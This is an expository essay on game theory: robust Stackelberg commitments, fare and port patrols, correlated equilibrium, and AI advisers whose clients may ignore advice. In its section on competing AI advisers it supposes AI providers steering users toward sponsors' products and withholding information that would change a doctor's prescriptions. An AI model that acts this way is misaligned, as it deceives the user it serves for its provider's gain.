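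The trial provides only indirect evidence for contingency plans, because both kinds of schedule included them. The sheriff's department had recommended against further tests of fixed schedules because it could not accept failures in the field. Delays averaged 12 minutes and occurred more than once per hour of patrol, so officers would often have been unable to follow a fixed schedule. The trial also couldn't measure deterrence, because riders had too little time to learn how likely a check was.

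### Replies that are almost best

Even if officers carry out the patrols exactly as planned, the opponent may not respond as expected. For example, if an employer commits to her ideal inspection rate of 40 percent, a worker loses nothing by shirking, but the employer's payoff falls from 18 to −14. Simultaneous play, without any commitment, would have given her 10. If she inspects slightly more often, the worker does lose by shirking.

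| Announced inspection rate | Worker's loss from shirking | Employer's payoff if the worker works | If the worker shirks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0 | 18 | −14 |
| 45% | 1 | 17.75 | −13.25 |
| 50% | 2 | 17.5 | −12.5 |

*Robust Stackelberg Equilibria* (Gan, Han and colleagues, 2023) turns this into a general method. The follower may choose any reply whose payoff to him is less than δ below that of his best reply, and the leader assumes that he picks whichever of these is worst for her. A robust Stackelberg equilibrium is the commitment that gives her the highest payoff under that assumption. If δ is 2 points, the employer should inspect 50 percent of the time, which lowers her payoff by half a point from the ideal and protects her from a loss of 32. The follower's loss must be strictly less than δ because some games would have no best commitment if he might also accept a loss of exactly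 δ. The employer needs a rule about ties for the same reason.

How much the leader loses by protecting herself this way depends on how strongly she can influence the follower. For each possible reply, there is a largest margin by which she can make it better for him than all the others. The smallest of these margins is the inducibility gap, Δ. In the inspection game, constant inspection makes working better by 12 points and no inspection makes shirking better by 8, so Δ is 8. Gan and colleagues prove that when δ is below Δ, the leader loses at most a fraction δ/Δ of her payoff range. The proof mixes her ideal commitment with the strategy that most favours the reply she wants. For δ = 2, the bound is a quarter of the employer's range, or 10 points, which is very conservative in this case.

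Once δ exceeds Δ, a small increase can suddenly lower the payoff a leader can guarantee. If the worker might accept a loss of just over 12 points, even constant inspection no longer ensures that the worker works, and the employer's guaranteed payoff drops from 15 to −5. A leader can't always avoid the problem by using a more familiar strategy. In one game that Gan and colleagues construct, the ordinary Stackelberg commitment and the strategy that prepares for any possible reply both fall short of the robust commitment by at least a quarter of the payoff range.

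Robust commitments are also harder to compute. Efficient methods exist for the ordinary equilibrium, but Gan and colleagues show that even approximating the robust one closely is NP-hard, so no efficient method can handle all large games unless P equals NP. The problem is still manageable when the follower has only a few possible replies. *Stackelberg Games with a Robust Leader* (2026) applies similar worst-case planning to games in continuous time, where several followers may settle on an equilibrium that is bad for the leader.

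### Opponents who learn from past patrols

An opponent seldom knows the patrol probabilities and usually has to estimate them from the patrols he has seen. Muthukumar and Sahai (2019), in *Robust Commitments and Partial Reputation*, study a follower who watches N past moves and treats the observed frequencies as the true ones. Unlike Bagwell's leader, the leader in their model is committed, and the follower knows it.

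In one of their examples, the leader chooses her first move with probability p. She earns p if the follower thinks that p is at most one half, and −p if he thinks it is higher. Her best commitment is one half, which should earn her 0.5. But a follower who sees a limited number of moves overestimates p about half the time, so her average payoff is about zero. More observations don't help, because p is exactly on the boundary and the follower's estimate is always about as likely to fall above it as below.

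The employer has the same problem. Suppose a worker looks at past days and shirks if inspections took place on fewer than 40 percent of them. The table shows the employer's average payoff.

| Past days the worker has seen | Inspect 40% | Inspect 45% | Inspect 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.8 | 9.5 | 12.3 |
| 100 | 3.2 | 13.6 | 17.0 |
| 1,000 | 2.4 | 17.7 | 17.5 |
| Knows the true rate | 18.0 | 17.8 | 17.5 |

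At the ideal rate of 40 percent, the employer does worse as the worker's information improves, until the worker knows the rate exactly. A higher rate protects the employer, and the more the worker has seen, the smaller the increase needs to be. Muthukumar and Sahai's general solution likewise moves the commitment slightly into the region where the follower's best reply is the one the leader wants, by a distance that shrinks as N grows. They prove that the leader's payoff then approaches the ideal. In simulated security games with five targets and random payoffs, these adjusted commitments did much better on average than the ideal ones. The leader also can't gain much by exploiting the follower's confusion, because any advantage over the ideal payoff shrinks at least as fast as 1/√N.

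### Almost every mixed commitment is unstable

The employer's problem is typical of games in which the best commitment involves randomising. Bulinski, White and Nguyen (2026), in *Pure or Unstable*, call a commitment unstable if the follower has another best response that leaves the leader worse off. They proved that in almost all games the leader has a single best commitment, which is either a definite move, and stable, or a random mix of moves, and unstable. "Almost all" means with probability 1 if one draws the payoffs at random from a continuous distribution.

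The proof is mostly geometric. For each of the follower's replies, the leader's strategies against which that reply is best form a region with flat sides. The leader's payoff changes at a constant rate in any direction across this region, so her best commitment lies at a corner. At some corners she plays one move with certainty. Any other corner that is her single best commitment must also touch the region of a different reply. If it didn't, she could shift her probabilities a little in either of two opposite directions without changing the reply, and at least one of these shifts would not lower her payoff, so the corner would not be her single best commitment. The follower is therefore indifferent between two replies at that corner, and only a coincidence in the payoffs would make the leader indifferent too.

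The loss is also unlikely to be negligible. When several replies are tied as the follower's best, the gap is the difference between the leader's highest and lowest payoffs from those replies. If the leader's payoffs are random numbers between −W and W, the chance that her best commitment is mixed but has a gap smaller than a small ε is at most proportional to ε/W.

Bulinski and colleagues compare their theorem with an earlier result by von Stengel and Zamir, who showed that in almost all games a leader can get arbitrarily close to her ideal payoff even if the follower breaks ties against her. The two results are compatible. The employer can earn nearly 18 by inspecting slightly more than 40 percent of the time, but the closer she gets to 40, the smaller the mistake needed to make a worker shirk. Software that reports only the ideal payoff and the exact commitment doesn't show her this choice.

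### Why zero-sum games escape

Zero-sum games are an exception to the rule about mixed commitments. If two replies give the follower the same payoff, they also give the leader the same payoff, so ties don't matter. If he misjudges her strategy and picks a worse reply, she gains what he loses. Muthukumar and Sahai give an example in which the leader should expect a payoff of 0.5 but averages 0.75 against a follower who has seen only one of her past moves.

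The metro's fare game has this property. If a rider faces a 1.5 percent chance of a check, the authority gets $1.50 on average whether or not he buys a ticket. If the chance is only 1 percent but he overestimates it and buys a ticket, the authority gets 50 cents more than it would on average if he hadn't. Delle Fave and colleagues could use the same schedules for riders who had no idea how likely a check was, because in a zero-sum game the best commitment also maximizes the revenue the authority is guaranteed, however riders behave.

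The exception covers only riders' mistakes. An officer who misses a train makes checks less likely, and riders can take advantage of that. The exception also depends on what the authority values. Suppose visible evasion encourages others, so the authority values a paid ticket at 50 cents more than the same amount in fines. An indifferent rider who decides to evade then costs the authority 50 cents, so a plan that puts many routes at exactly 1.5 percent becomes fragile in the same way as the 40 percent inspection rate.

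### Patrol boats and imperfect attackers

Planners for the US Coast Guard accounted for attackers' imperfect replies by estimating how likely each one was. Their system, PROTECT, schedules harbour patrols using a quantal response model of attackers' choices. Shieh, An and colleagues (2012) describe it in *PROTECT in the Ports of Boston, New York and Beyond*.

Planning for quantal response can require much more caution than planning for a small δ. In the inspection game, an inspection rate of 40 percent leaves the worker indifferent, so the worker shirks half the time at any finite precision λ and the employer earns only 2 points. If λ is 1, her best rate is about 64 percent, which earns her 16.6. If λ is 0.2, she should inspect every day, which earns her 13.3. A planner therefore needs a good estimate of λ, whereas the robust approach needs only a limit on how much the follower can lose through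 mistakes.

The Coast Guard began using PROTECT in Boston in April 2011 and in New York in early 2012, then decided to extend it to Los Angeles and Long Beach, according to The Maritime Executive's *USC Engineered AntiTerrorism System Deployed at Ports of Los Angeles*. The Coast Guard judged the Boston deployment a success, and one of its tests was whether crews could keep to the schedules. That is evidence about the intermediaries but not about the attackers. Delle Fave and colleagues note that researchers have struggled to evaluate such systems in real ports and airports. On the metro, by contrast, officers caught evaders every half hour, so three weeks were enough to compare two kinds of schedule.

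## AI advisers whose clients may not follow the advice

Someone who asks an AI system for advice can edit or ignore that advice, unlike a patrol officer, who is under orders. When that person is playing a game against others, the adviser is the principal and the client is the intermediary. A designer can also remove the client from the process and let the system make the move. *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026) compared these arrangements in an online bargaining experiment with 243 people.

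### The same model as adviser, coach and delegate

Three players each start with coloured chips, which they value differently, and nobody knows the others' values. On each of nine turns, one player proposes a swap, such as seven red chips for three green ones, and the other two privately accept or decline. If both accept, the software picks one of them at random to trade. A group's surplus is the total gain in the value of its chips, as a share of the largest gain it could have made.

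The language model Gemini 2.5 Flash helped players in three modes. As an adviser, it recommended a move that the player could accept or change. As a coach, it commented on a move the player had already drafted. As a delegate, it made the move itself, and the player could not veto it. Each of the 81 groups played one game in each mode, in random order, and players could choose to play any turn without help.

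| | Adviser | Coach | Delegate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offers made with the model's help | 55% | 43% | 49% |
| Replies to offers made with its help | 29% | 27% | 26% |
| Group surplus, compared with people alone | +0.006 | +0.026 | +0.084 |
| Joint gain per accepted trade, offer made with help | 3.20 | 2.90 | 3.29 |
| Joint gain per accepted trade, offer made without help | 2.68 | 2.75 | 3.11 |
| Players who would choose this mode again | 44% | 15% | 19% |

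Players' preference for the adviser was clear and statistically significant, but the evidence for a gain from the delegate is only suggestive. If access to a delegate had no effect, a difference as large as 0.084 would arise about 3 percent of the time, or 10 percent after correcting for testing three modes at once. The paper's abstract nevertheless calls the gain significant. The estimate also looks too large. In simulations where the model played all three seats and so made every decision, groups reached a surplus of 0.595, only 0.058 more than the 0.537 for people alone. Players in the experiment delegated just half their offers and a quarter of their replies, approximately.

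The comparisons between modes are randomised, but the comparisons with people alone are not, because the results for people alone come from 72 groups in an earlier study with the same recruitment and pay. The model also took about 10 seconds of a 60-second turn to respond, which left players less time to consider its advice but made no difference when it acted as a delegate.

*What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* (2026), a review of chess research, distinguishes augmentation from synergy. AI help augments people if they do better with it than without it. The combination has synergy only if it also does better than the AI system alone. Groups with an adviser were estimated to reach about 0.543, barely above unaided people and below the model alone.

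### How much the clients changed

Players used the adviser for 55 percent of their offers and sent 71 percent of its suggestions unchanged, so about 39 percent of all offers in those games were exactly what the model suggested. When they edited an offer, they made the trade smaller 49 percent of the time and larger 37 percent of the time. They ignored the coach even more. Only 30.5 percent changed an offer after its comments, and they kept to their first decision on whether to accept a trade 96 percent of the time, even when the coach recommended the opposite.

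Zhu and colleagues call this the human filter and argue that it explains why the adviser didn't raise surplus. In games with an adviser, accepted trades were significantly better when the offer was made with the model's help, so players did lose by ignoring it. But the filter explains the delegate's advantage less well. Edits lowered the value of the average trade by only 0.58 chips out of about 12, and the offers that players made with the adviser's help were worth nearly as much as the delegate's. Multiplying the gains in the table by the number of trades shows that almost nine-tenths of the difference between adviser and delegate games came from offers that people made by themselves. There were more of these offers in delegate games, and they were worth more.

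The paper suggests that the delegate's bold offers encouraged everyone to trade more boldly. In games with the delegate, players who never used it to make an offer earned 0.218 on average, compared with 0.179 for players in human-only games, but this difference is not significant after correction. They may also have earned more because better bargainers chose not to delegate. Players did not know who was using the model, and might have been more suspicious of its offers if they had.

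### When it pays to follow a recommendation

A client can have good reason to ignore advice, and correlated equilibrium, which Robert Aumann introduced in 1974, describes when this is so. A mediator draws a combination of moves from a distribution that everyone knows and privately tells each player only that player's own part. The distribution is a correlated equilibrium if no player can gain by disobeying when the others obey. Write ρ(a, x) for the probability that the mediator tells player i to play a and the others to play x. Then for every recommended move a and every alternative b,

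Σ ρ(a, x) · [u_i(b, x) − u_i(a, x)] ≤ 0,

where the sum runs over the others' possible moves. These inequalities are the obedience constraints. Every Nash equilibrium satisfies them, because it is the special case in which the mediator draws each player's move independently.

Suppose two firms with the same adviser are deciding whether to expand. If both hold back, each earns 6. If only one expands, it earns 7 and the other earns 2. If both expand, each earns 0. The adviser picks one of three outcomes with equal probability: both hold back, only the first expands, or only the second expands. A firm that hears "expand" knows that the other is holding back, so it earns 7 if it obeys and 6 if it disobeys. A firm that hears "hold back" thinks the other is equally likely to expand or hold back, so it earns 4 on average if it obeys and 3.5 if it disobeys. Both therefore obey, and each earns 5 on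 average. Without an adviser, each would average 4.67 in the equilibrium where both randomise.

A firm still does best by following this advice if the other firm disregards its own advice at most a third of the time, no matter what the other firm does instead. The margin test, applied to each piece of advice, would guarantee this only if the other firm disregards its advice at most one time in 15.

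But the scheme is far more fragile if a firm's chance of disobeying depends on how much it loses by doing so. Suppose each firm decides whether to obey by the logit formula, with λ = 1. Even if the other firm always obeyed, a firm would follow advice to hold back only 62 percent of the time, because it loses only half a point by disobeying. That makes expanding too risky for a firm told to expand, which gives the other firm less reason to hold back. The only equilibrium is for each firm to hold back 57 percent of the time whatever the adviser recommends. When firms respond more precisely, with λ = 5, there is also an equilibrium in which they follow advice to hold back 94 percent of the time and advice to expand 98 percent of the time. A moderate amount of imprecision can make this kind of advice useless because it is worth following only if others follow theirs.

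### A model with slack in obedience

*Quantal Correlated Equilibrium in Normal Form Games* (Černý, An and Zhang, 2022) developed a version of correlated equilibrium for players who respond imperfectly to the mediator's signals. *Correlated Quantal Response Equilibrium* (Zhao, Jain and Subramanian, 2026) instead replaces the zero in each obedience constraint with a slack γ. A player may then follow a recommendation despite having something to gain by disobeying, as long as that gain multiplied by the probability of the recommendation is at most γ. The constraint therefore allows a larger gain from disobeying rare advice than from disobeying common advice.

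Usually, many distributions satisfy the relaxed constraints. Zhao and colleagues choose the one with the highest entropy, −Σ ρ log ρ, which spreads probability as evenly as the constraints allow. They prove that exactly one such distribution exists for any set of slacks. With no slack, it is a correlated equilibrium, and with enough slack, it makes every combination of moves equally likely.

In the expansion game, a slack of 0.25 on the advice to expand is enough to make all four outcomes equally likely. Even with no slack, the rule predicts that both firms expand 15 percent of the time, although the adviser could have avoided this completely. The model is therefore a way to describe play when little else is known about it, not a prediction of what a competent adviser would recommend.

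Zhao and colleagues fitted the model to twelve two-player games in which each player had two moves. They used published data on human play and collected 201,600 decisions from six OpenAI models. The table shows the average distance between the fitted and observed frequencies, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero for a perfect fit.

| Who played | Slack model | Logit |
|---|---|---|
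| Humans against humans | 0.0040 | 0.0093 |
| AI against AI | 0.235 | 0.243 |
| Humans against AI (constructed) | 0.100 | 0.089 |

The comparison on human play favours the slack model, which has four adjustable slacks in each of these games, while the logit model has one parameter and the frequencies of four outcomes have only three degrees of freedom. A fairer comparison uses a version with one slack for all players, whose distance from human play is 0.0072, still about a fifth lower than the logit model's. All these figures measure fit to the data used to set the models' parameters. The slack model also did better in all 56 comparisons with three AI players and in six of seven games with more moves, but it did poorly in some cases where the AI players nearly always chose the same move.

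Zhao and colleagues calculated the results of the human–AI games by multiplying the separate frequencies of human and AI moves, without anyone playing those games. This rules out any correlation between the two players' moves. The logit model assumes the same independence, so its better fit to these games is unsurprising. The human and AI players in the other games had no common adviser either, so none of the results test whether clients follow an adviser's advice.

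### Providers that play through their clients

So far the adviser has had no stake in the game. Shaki, Hartman and colleagues (2026), in *Who Is Really Playing?*, study AI providers that each advise a large population of clients and try to maximise those clients' total payoff. Clients meet at random to play a game, and neither they nor their providers know who advises the other side. All clients follow the advice they are given.

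If each provider advises only one role in the game, such as only buyers or only sellers, the possible outcomes are the same as without providers. New equilibria can appear when a provider advises several roles, because its clients then sometimes meet each other. In the paper's prisoner's dilemma, each player gets −2 if both cooperate and −4 if both defect, while a lone cooperator gets −5 and a lone defector gets 0. One provider advises 90 percent of clients in each role and the other advises 10 percent. In the only equilibrium, the large provider tells its clients to cooperate and the small one tells its clients to defect. The large provider's clients average

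0.9 × (−2) + 0.1 × (−5) = −2.3,

compared with −4 if it told them to defect. The small provider's clients mostly meet cooperators and average −0.4.

A large share of clients is a disadvantage here, but not in every game. When three players each choose a move and those in the majority split a prize, the larger of two providers does better. Shaki and colleagues also construct a game with ten roles in which only groups of exactly four matching players win. A provider with four roles earns 12.25 per client, while one with five earns about 10 because its fifth client can't join the winning group.

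### When half the clients defect anyway

In the prisoner's dilemma, the large provider has an incentive to recommend cooperation, but its clients do better by defecting. A client who defects while the others cooperate averages −0.4 instead of −2.3. Recommending cooperation violates the obedience constraints under any distribution of advice, because defecting is better against either move. The result therefore depends entirely on the assumption that clients comply.

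The next table is a new calculation from the paper's payoffs, not a result reported by Shaki and colleagues. It assumes that a fixed share of clients follow the advice and the rest always defect.

| Clients who follow advice | Large provider's clients, average | Its clients who cooperate | Any client who defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | −2.30 | −2.30 | −0.40 |
| 75% | −2.56 | −2.98 | −1.30 |
| 50% | −2.93 | −3.65 | −2.20 |
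| 25% | −3.41 | −4.33 | −3.10 |

If half of the large provider's clients defect regardless of its advice, 45 percent of the population cooperates. Recommending cooperation still gives its clients an average of about −2.9, compared with −4 if everyone defects. If a share r of them complies, their average is −4 + 2.6r − 0.9r². This is above −4 for any fixed r above zero, so the provider still has an incentive to recommend cooperation. However, the benefit shrinks as compliance falls, and clients who comply do worse than those who defect. At 25 percent compliance, those who comply do worse than if everyone defected.

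Compliance is unlikely to stay fixed if clients notice this. If they choose by the logit formula with λ = 1, only 23 percent cooperate in equilibrium and the average is −3.45. With λ = 2, only about 10 percent cooperate. More careful clients make the provider's advice less effective here, whereas they made it more effective in the expansion game, where following the advice was in their interest.

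Shaki and colleagues defend their assumption of full compliance by citing evidence that people often follow AI advice even against their own judgment, and by noting that some clients will be software. The bargaining experiment is evidence against the assumption, although its players could see what they stood to gain from each trade.

### Working out which provider deviated

When the game repeats, providers can reward and punish one another. Shaki and colleagues prove that sufficiently patient providers can get as close as they like to any feasible set of average payoffs that gives each provider more than the others could hold it down to, though only in a near-equilibrium. In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, both providers could recommend cooperation, which would give all their clients a payoff of −2.

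The hard part of the proof is deciding whom to punish, because providers see how clients behaved but not who advised them. The paper illustrates this with three suspects in a heist: a planner, a burglar and a driver. Each names one of the others to investigators. If each suspect is named once, all go free, but if two name the third, those two gain and the third pays a fine. Each of three providers advises 80 percent of the suspects in one role and 10 percent in each of the other two. Suppose the providers agree on advice under which everyone goes free, and then 1 percent too many burglars name the planner. The provider that advises most burglars seems the obvious provider to blame, but either of the others could also have caused this.

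The solution is to review one provider at a time. The provider under review gives its clients unusual instructions as a test, at random times that only it knows in advance. Everyone knows its share of clients, and therefore the largest change in behaviour it could cause alone. If another provider deviates often, one of its deviations will eventually coincide with a test, and the combined change will exceed that limit. The review then moves on to the next provider. If there are too many unusual rounds but none exceeds the limit, the other providers punish the one under review for a fixed period.

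Noncompliance makes it much harder to tell whether a provider has broken an agreement, unless everyone knows the rate of noncompliance. Suppose both providers in the prisoner's dilemma have agreed to recommend cooperation and half of all clients comply, so 50 percent cooperate. If the small provider secretly switches to recommending defection, cooperation falls to 45 percent. It would fall by the same amount if the small provider kept to the agreement and compliance dropped from 50 to 45 percent among all clients. A provider could also tell a few of its clients to defect and blame their disobedience. The paper's procedure treats any departure from the expected frequencies as unusual, so if compliance varied even slightly from round to round, providers would punish one another without cause.

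A fixed and known compliance rate is less of a problem. Providers can treat it as a channel and work out what to expect, though each provider's deviations have a smaller effect. Shaki and colleagues say their theorem extends to client shares that vary at random, as long as everyone knows the distribution. Something similar may hold for compliance that varies in a known way, but they do not prove this, and such a result would not cover an unexpected change in how much people trust AI advice.

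### Advice suited to the person who carries it out

An adviser who expects only partial compliance may do better to recommend something other than the best plan. Suppose a shortcut saves a driver 20 minutes if she makes two unusual turns, but adds 20 minutes if she makes the first and misses the second. The shortcut is the best route if she follows both instructions, but an adviser should recommend it only if she is more than 50 percent likely to follow the second. *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice* (2022) develops a general method for adjusting recommendations to partial compliance, and its simulations show that assuming full compliance can severely reduce performance. *Learning to Make Adherence-Aware Advice* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2023) adds the option of giving no advice, and its system learns how likely people are to follow its recommendations and gives advice only when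 it matters.

Computer analysis often recommends strong chess moves that human players cannot follow up. In *Designing Skill-Compatible AI*, Hamade, McIlroy-Young and colleagues (2024) built engines to avoid this problem and tested them in two team formats. In tag-team chess, a coin toss before each move decides whether the strong or the weak partner plays it. In hand-and-brain chess, the strong partner names a type of piece and the weak partner chooses a move with it. The weak partner was Maia, a program that imitates human play, at about the 20th percentile of players on an online chess site. The opposing team paired another copy of Maia with Leela, a superhuman engine.

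The most successful tag-team engine looked two moves ahead, one by each side, and allowed for the chance that either Maia would play next. It scored 66.5 percent against Leela's team, counting a draw as half a win, but only 14 percent against Leela in ordinary chess. Another engine scored 60 percent at hand-and-brain chess but under 1 percent against Leela alone. Weakness alone did not help, since Maia playing without a strong partner scored only 40 percent against Leela's team.

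The tag-team engine lost an average of 0.21 percentage points more winning probability per move than Leela, but its partner lost 0.84 points less per move than Leela's partner. That second difference came partly from helping its own partner and partly from setting traps for Leela's, so the result overstates how much the engine would help a partner when there is no weak opponent to exploit.

These gains depend on how well the engine is matched to its partner. Hamade and colleagues replaced Maia with 23 programs that each imitated a particular person, while the engine still planned for a generic player of similar strength. The engine's median score fell to 53.3 percent, though it still won significantly more than half the points with 18 of the programs. Engines designed for a stronger partner also worked with a weaker one, but engines designed for a weaker partner sometimes failed with a stronger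 one, perhaps because an engine built to anticipate blunders takes risks to exploit them. An engine trained with Maia lost when its partner was an equally weak program with a different style of play.

All the partners in that study were programs. *Understanding Role Switching in Human-AI Collaboration through Multimodal Behavioral Signals* (2025) had people play hand-and-brain chess with an AI system and choose before every turn which of them would pick the piece. *Partner-Aware Hierarchical Skill Discovery for Robust Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) tested agents that adapt to their partner's behaviour in a cooperative game. Teams of one person and one such agent earned 22 to 47 percent more than teams using an earlier method. *Personalized Help for Optimizing Low-Skilled Users' Strategy* (2024) found that in the strategy game Diplomacy, advice based on a player's own moves and messages improved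 results overall, even though novices did not follow it blindly and experienced players accepted less of it.

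## Competing AI advisers and an imperfect user

The advisers discussed so far wanted their clients to do well. A provider may instead have its own aims, such as selling a sponsor's products, and better advice technology then helps it steer people more effectively. In *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026) ask whether competition between such providers can protect a user who consults several of them. As before, the advisers are the principals and the user is their intermediary.

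### A doctor and three drug companies

In a version of the paper's main example, a doctor consults AI systems from three drug companies, each of which makes one of the three drugs she could prescribe. Each company wants the patient to get well, but it also gains an extra 0.3, on a payoff scale from 0 to 1, if she prescribes its own drug, so no company shares the doctor's aims. However, the average of the companies' payoffs is the patient's benefit plus 0.1, whichever drug she prescribes. Adding the same 0.1 for every drug doesn't change which one is best, so the companies' aims, averaged together, match the doctor's exactly.

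In general, let u(a, y) be the user's payoff from action a when the state of the world is y, and let U_i(a, y) be provider i's. The mixture assumption is that there are weights w_i, none negative and adding up to 1, and a constant c such that

|Σ w_i U_i(a, y) + c − u(a, y)| ≤ ε

for every action and every state. In the example, each weight is one third, c is −0.1 and ε is zero.

The assumption can also hold if every provider tries to serve the user but makes independent errors, because those errors average out. With four actions and ten states, the paper's formula requires 369 providers to ensure an ε of at most 0.1 with 95 percent probability, though fewer may be enough in practice.

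### Why competition helps the user

Each provider commits to a conversation rule, which determines its system's messages, given the system's information and what the user has said. Training and releasing a model is a commitment of this kind. The user learns the rules, talks to all the providers and then acts.

Let V be the user's payoff with a single adviser that shares her aims exactly, and N her payoff in any Nash equilibrium among the providers. Suppose one provider switches to the conversation that this ideal adviser would offer. She can ignore the other providers, so she now gets at least V. Suppose also that her behaviour after the switch doesn't depend on which provider made it. This is true if the conversation reveals her best action, since she will take that action whoever tells her.

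In equilibrium, no provider gains by switching. Multiply each provider's inequality by its weight w_i and add them up, and the weighted average of the providers' payoffs is no higher after the switch than before. But that average is always within ε of the user's own payoff minus c. After the switch it is at least V − c − ε, and in equilibrium it is at most N − c + ε. Therefore

V − c − ε ≤ N − c + ε, so N ≥ V − 2ε.

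If the user did any worse than this, the switch would raise the weighted average, so at least one provider would want to switch. This guarantee about the outcome holds even if no provider values honesty. Ravindran and Cui (2020), in *Competing Persuaders in Zero-Sum Games*, had already shown that a single listener learns enough to get her best possible payoff when the persuaders' aims are directly opposed.

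Advisers must respond to one another as well as have opposed interests. Collina and colleagues illustrate this with a judge who earns 2 for a correct verdict and 1 for a wrong one. The defendant is guilty with probability 2/3. The prosecutor earns 2 if the judge convicts a guilty person and 1 if she convicts an innocent one, while the defence lawyer earns 2 if she acquits an innocent person and 1 if she acquits a guilty one. The judge's payoff is the sum of theirs. If each side plans as though the judge will hear nobody else, the prosecutor reveals nothing, since the judge would convict anyway. The defence lawyer describes all innocent defendants and half of the guilty ones as innocent, which is just enough for an acquittal. The judge's average payoff is then 5/3, instead of the 2 she would earn by always ruling correctly. But a prosecutor who knows the lawyer's plan can double his payoff,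 from 2/3 to 4/3, by revealing the truth.

In another version of the game, the user tests all the providers and signs up with the one that serves her best. Only that provider then talks to her, so a change of strategy has the same outcome whichever provider makes it. The 2ε bound follows without any assumption about how much she can learn.

### A user who chooses imperfectly

When the user talks to everyone, the first proof works only if she learns exactly which action is best. Suppose she only comes close, and values two drugs at 0.701 and 0.700 after one company's conversation but at 0.700 and 0.701 after another's. If she always picks the drug she values more, she prescribes a different one in each case. The difference hardly matters to the patient, but a sale is worth 0.3 to a company. The providers' inequalities now compare different outcomes, so averaging them no longer implies anything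 about the user.

Collina and colleagues solve this by assuming that the user chooses by quantal response, which makes better actions more likely but not certain. In each round she honestly reports the payoff she expects from every action, and she makes her choice at the end. With a precision λ of 20, her chance of prescribing the first of those two drugs moves only from 50.5 to 49.5 percent. Which company informed her then makes little difference, and the averaging works again with a small correction. *Rationality-Robust Information Design* (2022) had studied one persuader facing such a user.

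The full bound compares her payoff with OPT, which is what she would get if she knew everything the providers know and chose perfectly. With n actions and K rounds of conversation, she gets at least

OPT − 2ε − [2(10ζ^(1/3) + δ) + e^(40λζ^(1/3)) − 1 + δ] − ln(n)/λ, where ζ = √(3n/(Kδ)).

Here δ is the chance that she and an honest adviser still disagree by more than ζ after K rounds. The result also requires her information and the provider's to be substitutes, meaning roughly that each is less useful to someone who already has the other.

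The user loses at most ln(n)/λ in utility by choosing imperfectly, and this bound falls as her precision λ rises. But a more precise user also reacts more sharply to small differences in belief. If two conversations leave her with beliefs that differ by at most ε′, the paper's bound on the total change in her choice probabilities is e^(2λε′) − 1, which rises with λ. The table shows both bounds for four actions.

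| λ | Cost of imperfect choice | Sensitivity, beliefs 0.01 apart | Sensitivity, each belief 0.01 from the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.28 | 0.11 | 0.22 |
| 20 | 0.07 | 0.49 | 1.23 |

The last column is higher because two beliefs that are each off by 0.01 can be 0.02 apart. The full bound uses this column, and at λ = 20 its value exceeds the payoff range, so the bound guarantees nothing.

Much of this sensitivity comes from the method of proof. A direct calculation shows that beliefs 0.01 apart can shift at most 10 percent of her choice probability at λ = 20, so a provider's average payoff changes by at most 0.10, not 0.49. The trade-off remains, but the best λ is higher than the paper's formula suggests. The bound on conversation length is looser still. For a belief error of 0.01 with four actions and δ = 0.01, the formula gives about 10²¹ rounds. Real conversations may need far fewer,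 but the theorem doesn't show this.

The user's soft choice helps the proof, but for any given beliefs she would do better by choosing more sharply. Collina and colleagues suggest that she might commit to choosing softly to get better information. Once the conversation is over, however, she would rather pick the option she thinks best, so the commitment works only if providers believe she will keep to it.

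### Testing the assumption and the equilibria

To test the mixture assumption, Collina and colleagues had a language model score 1,000 moral scenarios as an ordinary person would, and treated its scores as the user's utility. They created 100 providers by giving the same model 100 differently worded instructions. The best weighted mix's squared error was about 52 percent lower than the best single provider's. In a similar test with films, where average human ratings stood in for the user, the reduction was about 71 percent. An unweighted average did worse than the best single provider on films, so the weights matter. Mixtures of nine language models also matched individual Americans' answers to opinion polls better than any one of the models.

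These results support the idea that a mixture can fit better than any of its parts, but they don't establish the ε that the theorem requires, because they measure average error and ε is the largest error over all actions and states. The 100 providers were also all the same model with different instructions, which is a poor stand-in for companies with different commercial interests.

The equilibrium tests used the version in which the user picks one provider, with up to six providers and a single message. One of the invented markets has three states, taken here as equally likely. Each state has an ideal action, worth 0.92 to the user, and a compromise worth 0.78 to her and 0.70 to every provider. The first provider earns 0.95 from the ideal action in the first state but only 0.10 from the ideal actions in the others, so it recommends the ideal action in the first state and the compromise in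 the other two. The user averages 0.83. The second provider does best from the ideal action in the second state, but the user will choose it only if its offer is better overall, so it recommends the ideal action in the first two states. This raises her average to 0.87. The third provider then recommends the ideal action in all three states, and she gets 0.92.

In the markets tested, the user's payoff in the worst equilibrium was never below the theoretical lower bound and sometimes equaled it. Adding a second provider usually brought a large gain. The conference version of *Emergent Alignment via Competition* also reports that competition does not always help when the mixture assumption fails.

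### Biases that providers share

The doctor's market meets the assumption exactly, but only because she always prescribes a drug. If she can also prescribe nothing, the average company values any drug at 0.1 above the patient's benefit and no treatment at the patient's benefit. The best constant is halfway between 0.1 and 0, which makes ε 0.05 and weakens the guarantee by 0.1.

Suppose the drugs are equally good, and she divides her prescriptions evenly among them. Treatment benefits the 30 percent of patients who need it by 0.5 and harms the rest by 0.08 through side effects. If she can't tell who needs it, she treats everyone, and the average benefit is 0.094 instead of the 0.15 she would achieve by treating only those who need it. Each company earns 0.1 on average from an unnecessary prescription and counts the side effects as a loss of 0.08, so none of them gains by telling her who needs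 treatment.

A fourth company would fix this, because each company's average gain would fall to 0.075 and each would do better by being honest. Competition therefore weakens a bias towards one's own product, but not a bias that every provider has in full. If every company earned 0.1 from any prescription, whoever made the drug, a hundred companies could keep quiet as easily as three.

There is evidence that AI models share errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that two models often give the same answer when both are wrong, and that more accurate models do so more often. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), which used a small sample, four models from two companies all answered six of 46 hard science questions wrongly. Shared factual mistakes are different from shared aims, but they weaken the case that providers' failures are independent and average out.

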